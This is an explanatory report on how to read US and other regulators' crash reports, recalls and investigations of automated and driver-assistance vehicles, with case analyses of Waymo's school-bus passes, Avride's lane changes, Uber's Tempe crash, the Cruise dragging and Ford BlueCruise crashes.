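NHTSA publishes its data as three spreadsheets, one for ADS, one for Level 2, and one for crashes in which the company didn't specify the system. Adding up the rows overcounts crashes, because one crash can produce an initial report, several updates and a report from a second company. The total for each company is the number of different "Same Incident ID" values among its reports, counting only the latest version of each report. NHTSA generates that identifier to link reports of the same crash, but it can be missing or wrong if the company entered the vehicle's details incorrectly. Searching the same filtered list for the standard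 redaction label gives the share of narratives that are redacted. That figure needs a date, because Tesla's release of its narratives changed it for months of past crashes at once. Reports from before June 2025 are in a separate archive, and in some of them companies classified Level 2 systems as ADS or the reverse.

A single company's published crash totals can differ greatly by setting. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* covers the robotaxi service's first months, up to January 2026. For Tesla's driver assistance, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post by a critic of the company, counts 950 crashes with air bags deployed between January and September 2026, 536 of them on highways. At that pace Tesla would file about 1,270 such reports in a year, roughly a third of all the Level 2 reports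 NHTSA expects from 43 manufacturers.

Tesla has many cars on the road, its customers use the feature a lot, and its cars send back data that other manufacturers' cars may not. These factors can all raise its number of reported crashes, so a high number doesn't show that its system is the most dangerous. The order doesn't collect fleet sizes or miles driven, so calculating a crash rate requires figures from elsewhere.

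### California asked for causes

For years, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated cars to file a yearly list of disengagements, with a description of what led to each one. The federal form doesn't collect this information. A disengagement occurs when the system or the safety operator switches the car from automated driving to human control during a test. Most disengagements don't involve a crash, so the lists included errors that somebody caught in time.

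Banerjee and colleagues' *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018) is the best-known attempt to identify the causes of failures from these reports. It uses the filings for 2014 to 2017, which covered 144 vehicles, about 1.1 million automated miles, 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. Banerjee and colleagues converted the reports into machine-readable text, built a dictionary of phrases that indicated particular faults, and used it to sort the disengagements into categories. They attributed 64 percent of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems for perception and for decision and control.

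That figure is out of date, since the cars and their software have changed almost entirely. It also depended on the companies' own wording. Waymo, for example, used labels such as "perception discrepancy" and "unwanted maneuver of the vehicle". The first at least points to a part of the system, but the second describes only what the car did, and the cause could have been a learned prediction, a hand-written planning rule or an error in the map. Attributing such cases to machine learning requires an assumption about how each company built its planner, which the filings didn't include. Companies also had some freedom to decide which disengagements were relevant to safety and had to be listed, so a company that reported candidly could look worse than one that reported little.

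The disengagement reports also covered only testing. Once a company moved its cars to a commercial deployment permit, the reports no longer included their disengagements, just as the cars began to carry paying passengers. In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven. That rulemaking was still under way at the end of 2025, so anyone using newer California data should check the current regulations. Companies with testing permits have also had to report collisions within ten days. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which gives the state a record of some errors that hurt nobody.

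### Reporting duties in the EU, the UK and China

At the end of 2025, none of these three jurisdictions published a crash-by-crash file comparable to NHTSA's. In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle to report safety-critical occurrences to the authority that approved the vehicle, and UN Regulation 171 sets a similar duty for newer Level 2 systems. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but it largely leaves vehicles to the approval rules.

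Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government demand safety information from the companies behind self-driving cars, and makes it a crime to withhold or falsify some of it. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so it has produced little public information so far.

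China's 2021 national rules for road tests come closest to requiring the information that NHTSA's form omits. After a crash that kills or seriously injures someone, the testing company must inform the provincial and city authorities within 24 hours. Once the police determine liability, the company must also submit a full analysis of the cause. Those analyses go to the authorities, and foreign readers seldom see them.

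## Reading recalls and defect investigations

Defect investigations and recalls provide more detail than crash reports, because NHTSA's defects office can demand engineering records from a company, and a company that recalls a product must describe the fault and the remedy. NHTSA publishes many of these documents under numbers such as PE25013 or 25E-084. They are often the best official evidence about driving-software failures, but they mostly describe how the vehicle behaved, and a company can complete a recall without naming the part of the software at fault.

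### From a complaint to a recall query

Anyone can complain to NHTSA about a vehicle. Its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) reads complaints alongside crash reports, manufacturers' data and news coverage, looking for defects that pose an unreasonable safety risk. If it suspects one, it opens a preliminary evaluation (PE), in which it gathers incident reports and questions the manufacturer. If the concern remains, it can move to an engineering analysis (EA), with closer technical work such as vehicle tests. NHTSA can then press for a recall and ultimately order one, though manufacturers nearly always start one before being ordered to. After a recall, it can open a recall query (RQ) to examine whether the remedy was adequate and the recall covered the right vehicles.

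The Tesla Autopilot case went through every stage. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in June 2022. Tesla recalled 2 million cars in December 2023 to update their software. In April 2024 NHTSA closed the analysis and opened a recall query, partly because cars with the updated software had crashed.

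A manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists, whether or not there is an investigation. This legal duty applies even to recalls that companies call voluntary. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update, which the company may have installed long before it filed the recall report. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May 2025, covers software older than the company's release of 7 November 2024.

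Three documents matter most to a reader:

- The opening résumé of an investigation records what prompted it, the estimated number of vehicles, the incidents known so far and the behaviour that worries NHTSA. It is a statement of concern, and NHTSA has found nothing yet.
- The information request lists what NHTSA wants from the company.
- The recall report, called a Part 573 report after the regulation behind it, covers the number of vehicles, the defect, the risk, the events that led to the decision, and the remedy.

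NHTSA can request nearly everything an outsider would like to know about a failure, but the public may never see the answers. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), about school buses, NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version in each incident, the paths the car had planned, its predictions about other road users, and the "failure mechanism(s)". A company that doesn't answer fully risks fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. In a separate investigation, into a car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, the public copy of Waymo's reply includes a question about school zones, but the answer is blank.

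Recall reports also change, so it helps to check for amendments. The version of the freeway construction-zone recall report that NHTSA received on 17 June 2026 states only that a remedy "will enhance" the cars' performance. A second version on 2 July gave the details.

### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a local television station, WXIA-TV, aired a video of the incident. ODI opened PE25013 on 17 October based on that one incident, in which nobody was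 hurt. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and ODI judged it likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

The Austin school district's buses have cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. By October the cameras had recorded 12 passes by Waymo cars, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and the district wrote to the company on 29 October. A later letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), gives a total of 19, or 1.5 a week. In one case a student was still in the road.

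Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had written to reassure the district. This alarmed the district, but the five don't show that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing the new software until 17 November and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to 14 November.

On 24 November Topka, the head of ODI, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall for that fix (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It formally filed the recall, 25E-084, which covers 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December, more than three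 weeks after it had finished installing the remedy.

By then there was already evidence against the remedy. On 1 December a Waymo had passed an Austin school bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a school district statement in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses*. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 passes by mid-January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates the causes of accidents but can't order recalls, opened its own investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026).

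On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and closed PE25013. It reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. In the query, NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

### A changed prediction, and a wrong answer from Michigan

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) leaves the field for the cause blank but gives an explanation in the description of the defect. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle,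 and drove on to clear the path.

This comes close to identifying a learned component. Waymo uses learned models for prediction, so the August change probably involved one. But Waymo doesn't confirm that, and the rule about not holding up buses may have been ordinary code. As Waymo describes the remedy, the car no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights. There may have been both an error in the prediction component and a badly chosen priority in planning, and the filing doesn't separate the two.

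Waymo's explanation also can't account for every pass. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release and dates the first known case to 22 September. Yet The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six passes in Atlanta since May, and any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, while the two school districts had counted 25 passes by mid-November, though some passes may never have led to a citation.

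The pass on 12 January 2026 happened differently. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming bus. The car then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who give its cars information or advice, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the car drove past.

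The agent's answer was wrong, but the automated system also contributed. The software sent the agent a query about a bus with flashing red lights even though the day was clear and dry, which may mean that a learned perception component was uncertain. Waymo had also designed the system so that a single "No" from an agent could send a car past an extended stop arm. When the NTSB published its report in March, it had not determined a probable cause and was still investigating the other Austin passes. In the first item of its December information request, NHTSA had asked Waymo what part remote assistance plays around school buses.

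### The comparison with human drivers

KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the November updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area", but gives no supporting figures. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the filing doesn't include those rates.

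The claim could well be true, because human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. School Bus Fleet relays a report of thousands of stop-arm violations in Austin that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident. But human drivers vastly outnumber Waymo's cars, so a fair comparison needs the share of encounters with a stopped bus that end in an illegal pass. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars had encountered one. Peña also cited Waymo's low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians, but that rate doesn't capture the passes in the recall, because none led to a collision. NHTSA is investigating whether the cars obey the law, and a car can do better than the average driver and still break it.

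Austin's figures suggest the update helped. The district recorded 19 passes in the twelve and a half weeks to 14 November and five in the following two months, so the rate fell from about 1.5 a week to 0.6. School holidays account for some of the drop.

NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the fix may not contradict this, because it is a share of a total, not a rate. The period after the fix was probably much longer, and Waymo's fleet was growing. NHTSA must also know of many passes that the press has not reported. If its list includes all 25 passes from Austin and Atlanta before the fix, it must include at least 26 from after the fix for those to be the majority. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an unsigned blog post based on the filing, points out that the total is hidden. News reports in November 2026 still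 gave Austin's old figure of 19.

In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a pass is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it, and schools close for the summer. If the passes did stop in March, the cause was probably something later than the November 2025 update.

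### Avride's crashes with an operator aboard

The Avride investigation began with crash reports the company filed under the Standing General Order. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), which opened PE26003 in May, lists 18 reports of 16 crashes because Avride filed three versions of one report. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation watched video of each crash and saw cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead, and hitting objects that stuck out into the lane. An operator was in the driver's seat in every crash, and one person allegedly suffered a minor injury.

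ODI wrote that the crashes may indicate "insufficient competence", a description of the driving that could fit a fault in perception, prediction or planning. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), filed in August for 223 vehicles, attributes the problem to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the system may make inaccurate sideways moves "with high confidence". Engineers often use "confidence" for the score a trained network attaches to its output, so this may describe a learned component that gave a wrong output a high score, though Avride doesn't name one. The remedy limits lane changes, which can restrict the effects of a faulty network without retraining it.

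The recall covers only the sideways moves, not the failures to slow down or to avoid objects. According to the recall report, supervision didn't prevent these crashes because the car could swerve with too little warning for the operator to correct it. Avride counts 21 incidents, while NHTSA's opening document lists 16, and neither document explains the difference.

Avride concluded in August, from a review of past incidents, disengagements and near misses, that updates released between January and March had already solved the problem. The filing contains no test results. The last of these updates reached the whole fleet on 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened. In August Avride was still installing another update, which warns the operator of a likely collision in case the behaviour returns. In its defence, Avride has said publicly that incidents have steadily declined relative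 to mileage, according to The Machine Record. The same register lists another Avride crash, with an SUV in Austin in May, and the narrative of that crash could show whether the car had again moved sideways.

### A car that saw the water

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the recall report that NHTSA published, the car detected potentially impassable water, slowed down and kept going. Detection therefore worked, at least in part. Waymo left the cause blank in the report, but the fault could lie in how the system judged the depth, or in a planning decision to slow down when it should have stopped.

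The recall covers software going back to March 2022 in two generations of the system, so a single recent update can't be to blame. The defect looks more like a functional insufficiency, in that the design had never dealt properly with deep water on faster roads. On the day of the event, Waymo restricted where and when its cars drive, and four days later it decided on a recall. The interim restrictions, applied through weather controls and map changes, made cars less likely to meet a flood but left the driving software unchanged.

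### Ten recalls compared

Other companies have sometimes been more specific. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers robotaxis and test cars that crossed lane lines near intersections, 62 times by the company's count, and lists "mislabeled double parked vehicles" among the causes. Labelling objects is a perception task, so this is about as close as a company comes to admitting a component error in a recall report. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) followed a single event in which a robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene.

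Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, twice blamed prediction. In 2022 it recalled 80 cars after one of them, turning left, crashed with an oncoming car whose path it had predicted wrongly. In 2023 it recalled 300 after a car hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. (It later recalled 950 over what its cars did after a collision, following the October 2023 crash in which one dragged a pedestrian.)

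A recall of driving software may have nothing to do with a learned component. In 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their software let them roll slowly through all-way stops. Tesla had designed the software to do this when it detected no other traffic.

| Recall and vehicles | Behaviour described | Cause stated | Can a learned component be identified? | Who found the problem first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
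| Waymo, school buses (2025): 3,067 | Drove on while a bus still had its signals out | Changed method of predicting other road users | Probably prediction | Unclear: school reports appear to predate Waymo's first known case |
| Waymo, flooded roads (2026): 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for deep water | None | No | Apparently Waymo, after one event |
| Waymo, freeway construction (2026): 3,871 | Entered work zones at speed | Field blank; description mentions poor recognition "and/or" wrong priorities | Possibly perception | Not stated |
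| Avride (2026): 223 | Moved sideways without leaving room for other vehicles | Inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence" | Hinted at, not named | NHTSA saw the pattern in Avride's reports |
| Zoox, lane lines (2025): 332 | Crossed lines near intersections | Mislabelled vehicles, route changes, clumsy attempts to keep junctions clear | Very probably perception, for some events | Zoox |
| Zoox, smoke (2026): 105 | Might not detect or respond to heavy smoke | None | Probably perception | Zoox, after one event |
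| Cruise, left turns (2022): 80 | Turned into the path of an oncoming car | Wrong prediction of that car's path | Probably prediction | Cruise, after a crash |
| Cruise, bus (2023): 300 | Hit an articulated bus from behind | Wrong prediction of how the bus would move | Probably prediction | Cruise, after a crash |
| Tesla, rolling stops (2022): about 54,000 | Rolled through all-way stops | Deliberate feature | No, a design choice | NHTSA raised it with Tesla |
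| Tesla, Autopilot (2023): 2 million | Let drivers misuse the system | Too few safeguards against misuse | No | NHTSA |

### What "software may" leaves out

NHTSA gives each recall a short title, and the titles for driving software follow a pattern of naming the software and what the vehicle may do. Examples are *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) and *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). NHTSA titled the Avride recall *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), which omits even the company's hint about high confidence. "Software" covers both trained networks and hand-written code. NHTSA's component category for the barrier and construction-zone recalls, which ends in "autonomous/self driving: software", doesn't distinguish them either.

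The word "may" in a recall report doesn't indicate how often a defect causes a failure. Waymo's construction-zone report estimates that 100 percent of the vehicles have the defect, but describes 13 events in a fleet of 3,871. The 100 percent means that every car had the affected software, not that every car had driven into a work zone or that any car would do so every time it encountered one.

The verbs in the description and the remedy are the best clue to which component failed. "Detect", "recognise", "label" and "classify" point to perception, and "predict" points to prediction. These are the stages most likely to be learned. Parashuraman and Singh Pardesi (2025) report that the carmaker Rivian recalled driver-assistance software that "misclassified a low-speed vehicle", which very probably means a neural network made the error. "Prioritise" points to planning, where the fault could be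 in learned or hand-written software. Because Waymo's construction-zone report uses "and/or", a reader can't tell how many of the seven cars that entered Bay Area work zones on 18 May had failed to recognise them.

### Why a remedy date isn't proof of a remedy

The remedy date in a recall report is the day the company finished installing the remedy. NHTSA's follow-up reports count the vehicles remedied, including those inspected and found not to need the remedy. For one recall of 24,214 vehicles, NHTSA (2026) lists 24,150 as remedied. This count is useful for a faulty air bag, because replacing the part normally removes the danger. It is less useful for driving software, because an update may correct the situations engineers examined and miss others that produce the same behaviour. The filings seldom include results from testing a fix before its release.

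Zoox disclosed that its update of 7 November 2025 addressed only some of the lane crossings. It kept monitoring its cars and released another update in December. Waymo finished installing its construction-zone remedy in June 2026, but recalled its cars again in November, partly over closed freeway lanes. Readers can check whether a remedy worked by looking for the same behaviour after the installation date in later recalls, recall queries and local records such as Austin's bus videos. They also need to allow for changes in the amount of driving.

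Closing an investigation doesn't prove that the problem has been fixed. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating unexpected driving behaviour by Waymo vehicles, including entering construction zones. Asianet Newsable (2025) reports that NHTSA closed the case in July 2025, citing Waymo's recalls. Waymo filed its construction-zone recall eleven months later.

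## Deciding whether a learned component caused a crash

Waymo's description of its school-bus recall pointed to a changed method of prediction, but outsiders couldn't check whether a learned model had erred. To show that a learned component caused a crash, an investigator has to trace the event from what the sensors recorded to what the brakes did. Enough information is public to attempt this for four crashes, which involved an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona (2018), a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco (2023), and Fords using BlueCruise in San Antonio and Philadelphia (both 2024). Three of the four crashes were fatal, and ordinary collisions seldom get this much scrutiny.

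### Five steps to a verdict

1. Rebuild the timeline. Put the sensor detections, the system's internal outputs, its commands and the human's actions on one clock, counting back from the impact.
2. Find the first wrong internal output by comparing what the system recorded with what was really on the road.
3. Ask whether a correct output would have prevented the harm.
4. Ask whether the rest of the system, including any human supervisor, should have coped with the wrong output.
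5. State the confidence of the answer and what is missing.

People most often skip the third step, which is to check whether the component's error contributed to the crash. A network can mislabel a van as a lorry just before a crash without affecting the crash at all. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights and altered the information passing from perception to control. They ran 9,661 simulations with an error inserted and 8,695 without. Missed objects, phantom objects, blind regions, delays and angular errors all significantly raised the odds of a collision. An error they call linear drift brought cars closer together but did not significantly raise those odds. These results are averages for one kind of junction in one simulator, so they can't show whether an error contributed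 to a particular crash. To find that out, an engineer has to replay the recording of that crash with the wrong output corrected.

The fifth step needs only three grades. A learned component's role is established if the logs show its wrong output and a replay or calculation shows that correcting that output would have prevented the harm. Its role is probable if the logs show the wrong output but whether correcting it would have prevented the harm depends on assumptions. Its role is merely possible if the public knows how the vehicle behaved but nothing about its internal outputs.

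### Who holds the evidence

| Step | Data needed | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Speed, braking, steering, and when the automation was on | Police can read some of it from the airbag module; the company has the rest |
| First wrong output | Sensor recordings, software version, and object tracks (the system's running record of each object's position, speed and label) | The company |
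| Effect of a correct output | The same software and map, and a simulator to replay the event | The company |
| Whether the rest should have coped | Design documents, driver-monitoring records, the supervisor's instructions | The company, and investigators who obtain them |
| Confidence | A list of missing or withheld data | Anyone with the published report, if it is candid |

Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have determined whether BlueCruise was on in the Ford crashes. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how police read the airbag modules, which recorded speed and braking. The driver-monitoring and BlueCruise modules were encrypted, so Ford had to decrypt them, and for one of them it also needed a special tool from the supplier.

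US rules don't require cars to record anything about driver assistance. A 2024 amendment extended the pre-crash data that event data recorders must keep from 5 seconds to 20, but added no data on automation. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. That would usually show whether the automation was on, but it wouldn't necessarily explain why a camera network missed a car, because that requires the object tracks.

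### Uber in Tempe: labels that kept changing

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's prototype automated driving system was approaching at about 44 mph with a safety operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the system recorded.

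| Seconds before impact | Label | Where the system expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere: static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, but partly in the car's path |
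| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Press accounts of this timeline need checking against the final report. Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) gives the preliminary figures, which put the first detection 6 seconds before impact and the decision that emergency braking was needed at 1.3 seconds. It also wrongly credits the detection to Volvo's software. Smart Cities Dive has the final figures but wrongly includes "pedestrian" among the labels the system gave Herzberg.

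The first wrong output was therefore the "vehicle" label at 5.6 seconds. On its own it did little harm, since the car had plenty of time left. The trouble came from how the labels interacted with a design rule. Each time the label changed, the system discarded the object's tracking history, so it couldn't calculate that Herzberg was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Companies normally use trained networks to sort lidar returns into vehicles, bicycles and people, so the labels were very probably component errors. The rule about tracking history looks like an ordinary design decision.

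A steady, correct label would probably have revealed that the pedestrian was crossing. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system didn't assign a destination to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict their path from their observed speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Fortune (2019) and other outlets described this limitation less exactly, saying that the car wasn't programmed to react to jaywalkers.

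The car also had time to stop. It was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, and could have stopped in about 42 metres even with Uber's limits on how hard the system could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly braking could build up. Uber also replayed the sensor data through later software, which recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. But that software differed in several ways, so the replay doesn't isolate the effect of better labels.

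The rest of the system should have compensated but did not. When it detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and relied on the operator to act during it. Braking immediately would have been too late to stop the car but could have reduced its speed. After the delay, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently because, as KPBS (2019) reports, its braking was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

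The operator was looking away from the road for at least the last five seconds before the crash, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Uber prohibited phones at the wheel but couldn't produce records showing when anyone had checked compliance. The NTSB's statement of probable cause, quoted in The Nation Thailand, attributes the crash to the operator's failure to monitor the road because of visual distraction. It lists Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors but names no software component, so someone who read only that statement would conclude that machine learning had nothing to do with the crash.

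A learned component was probably partly responsible for the crash. The logs show the wrong labels, but nobody has published a replay that corrects only those labels.

Fortune reports that the NTSB released more than 400 pages on this crash. Because the crash was fatal and an independent agency investigated it, this abandoned prototype has better public documentation than most of the robotaxis now carrying passengers.

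### Cruise in San Francisco: the second movement

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The main account is a January 2024 report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise paid for both, which is a reason to be wary of findings that favour the company, but the most important technical findings do not favour it.

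The pedestrian was harmed twice, and the procedure has to treat each harm separately. The Cruise car had very little time to respond once she was in its lane. It was travelling at about 19 mph, braked just before the impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that driving systems should recognise and respond to nearby mishaps, as a careful person would after seeing the Nissan hit someone. By that standard, the car's planning was inadequate even before she fell in front of it.

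The second harm has a clearer cause. The car stopped, and its collision-detection software wrongly identified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so it moved off with the pedestrian underneath, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the system detected her legs only briefly and didn't classify or track them. It ended the manoeuvre because of abnormal wheel movement and never recognised that a person was under the car.

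The system produced two wrong outputs, the missing object track and the "side impact" label, and correcting either would probably have kept the car still. The missing track very probably involved a learned perception component. The published material doesn't establish whether the collision detector was learned. But a car that has just hit something and can no longer locate a person who was in front of it shouldn't move, whatever type of impact it has recorded. Exponent similarly said that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on. The evidence therefore nearly establishes that the dragging was mainly a failure of post-crash logic, and a learned component probably contributed.

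Cruise's first account would have led to a different verdict. The day after the crash, its staff played the video to regulators without mentioning the dragging, and connection problems interfered with some of the showings. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. Their timeline effectively ended at the first stop, so anyone applying the five steps to it would have concluded that the robotaxi braked for a pedestrian whom another driver had thrown in front of it.

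Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and hostility towards regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to deceive regulators. Prosecutors were harsher, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities regulator $112,500. California's DMV had suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The financial penalties were for incomplete disclosure, so their size doesn't indicate how badly the software performed.

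### Ford BlueCruise: one crash with data and one without

In both Ford crashes, a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car on a highway at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked. In the Philadelphia crash, the BlueCruise module recorded data every 0.2 seconds for the last two seconds before impact. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, it recorded a moving vehicle about 233 feet ahead and to the right, which the NTSB believes was a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. It recorded no vehicle from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds. At 0.4 seconds, it recorded a stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead with a confidence of zero on a scale of zero to five, and automatic emergency braking required a five.

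The module also saved a few small camera images. The one from a second before impact shows the stopped Hyundai Elantra about 100 feet ahead, with what appears to be a person beside it. The log recorded no vehicle at that moment. Outsiders can check this component error, which is rarely possible. The camera's object detection is almost certainly learned, although the NTSB report doesn't state this.

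It is harder to say whether a correct detection would have prevented the deaths. If braking reaches its full force of 1 g after 0.2 seconds, as the NTSB assumes in a worked example, a car at 71 mph needs about 189 feet to stop. Two seconds before the impact, the Ford was 209 feet away, so an immediate and fully confident detection would have left just enough room to stop. One second before, when the camera took that image, full braking would still have left an impact at about 50 mph. The system therefore needed a correct detection by the start of the recording, and nobody knows whether the Genesis was blocking its view until then.

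Even if the system had correctly detected the stopped car, a design rule would have prevented adaptive cruise control from slowing for it, leaving only emergency braking. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control doesn't slow for vehicles it has never observed moving, because radar and cameras can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and sudden braking on a highway is dangerous. Ford told the NTSB it wouldn't expect current systems of this type to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake in such conditions. The miss was therefore consistent with the designers' expectations, which makes it a functional insufficiency. The system had also let the driver travel at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. At 45 mph the rule wouldn't have applied, and the NTSB concluded that the collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to help.

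The human driver was supposed to cover that known insufficiency, but this safeguard had weaknesses too. The Philadelphia driver's estimated blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal standard for presuming impairment, and a camera image shows her holding what looks like a phone. Because she held it between her eyes and the windscreen, the driver-monitoring system recorded with high confidence that she was attentive. In San Antonio the driver kept glancing at the navigation screen, and the monitor also rated him attentive. It was designed to reset its distraction timer after the driver looked at the road for only 0.2 seconds.

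The San Antonio crash cannot be analyzed past the second step because the car's BlueCruise module recorded nothing about it. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power prevented the recording, but police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, and the NTSB never found out why the data were missing. Data from other modules show that emergency braking was enabled but the car never requested it. The camera may have missed the stopped Honda, or the system may have detected it with too little confidence. Ford learned of the crash from a social media post, too late to begin its own inquiry while the evidence was fresh.

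The NTSB lists the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash, even though the detection data from that crash are missing. It doesn't list this factor for Philadelphia, where the data survive, and instead cites Ford's poor integration of speed control. The San Antonio finding is sound for the whole system, which plainly didn't respond, but it can't be used as evidence about a particular network.

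Ford told WardsAuto that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the NTSB's findings if "failure" means a part stopped working as built. But Ford's statement doesn't address the criticism that the system, as built, couldn't handle a stopped car at highway speed and let drivers stop watching for one. Ford also called alcohol impairment a key factor in the crashes. That is fair for Philadelphia, but in San Antonio the driver with alcohol in his blood was in the stopped Honda, and police found no sign of intoxication in the Ford's driver.

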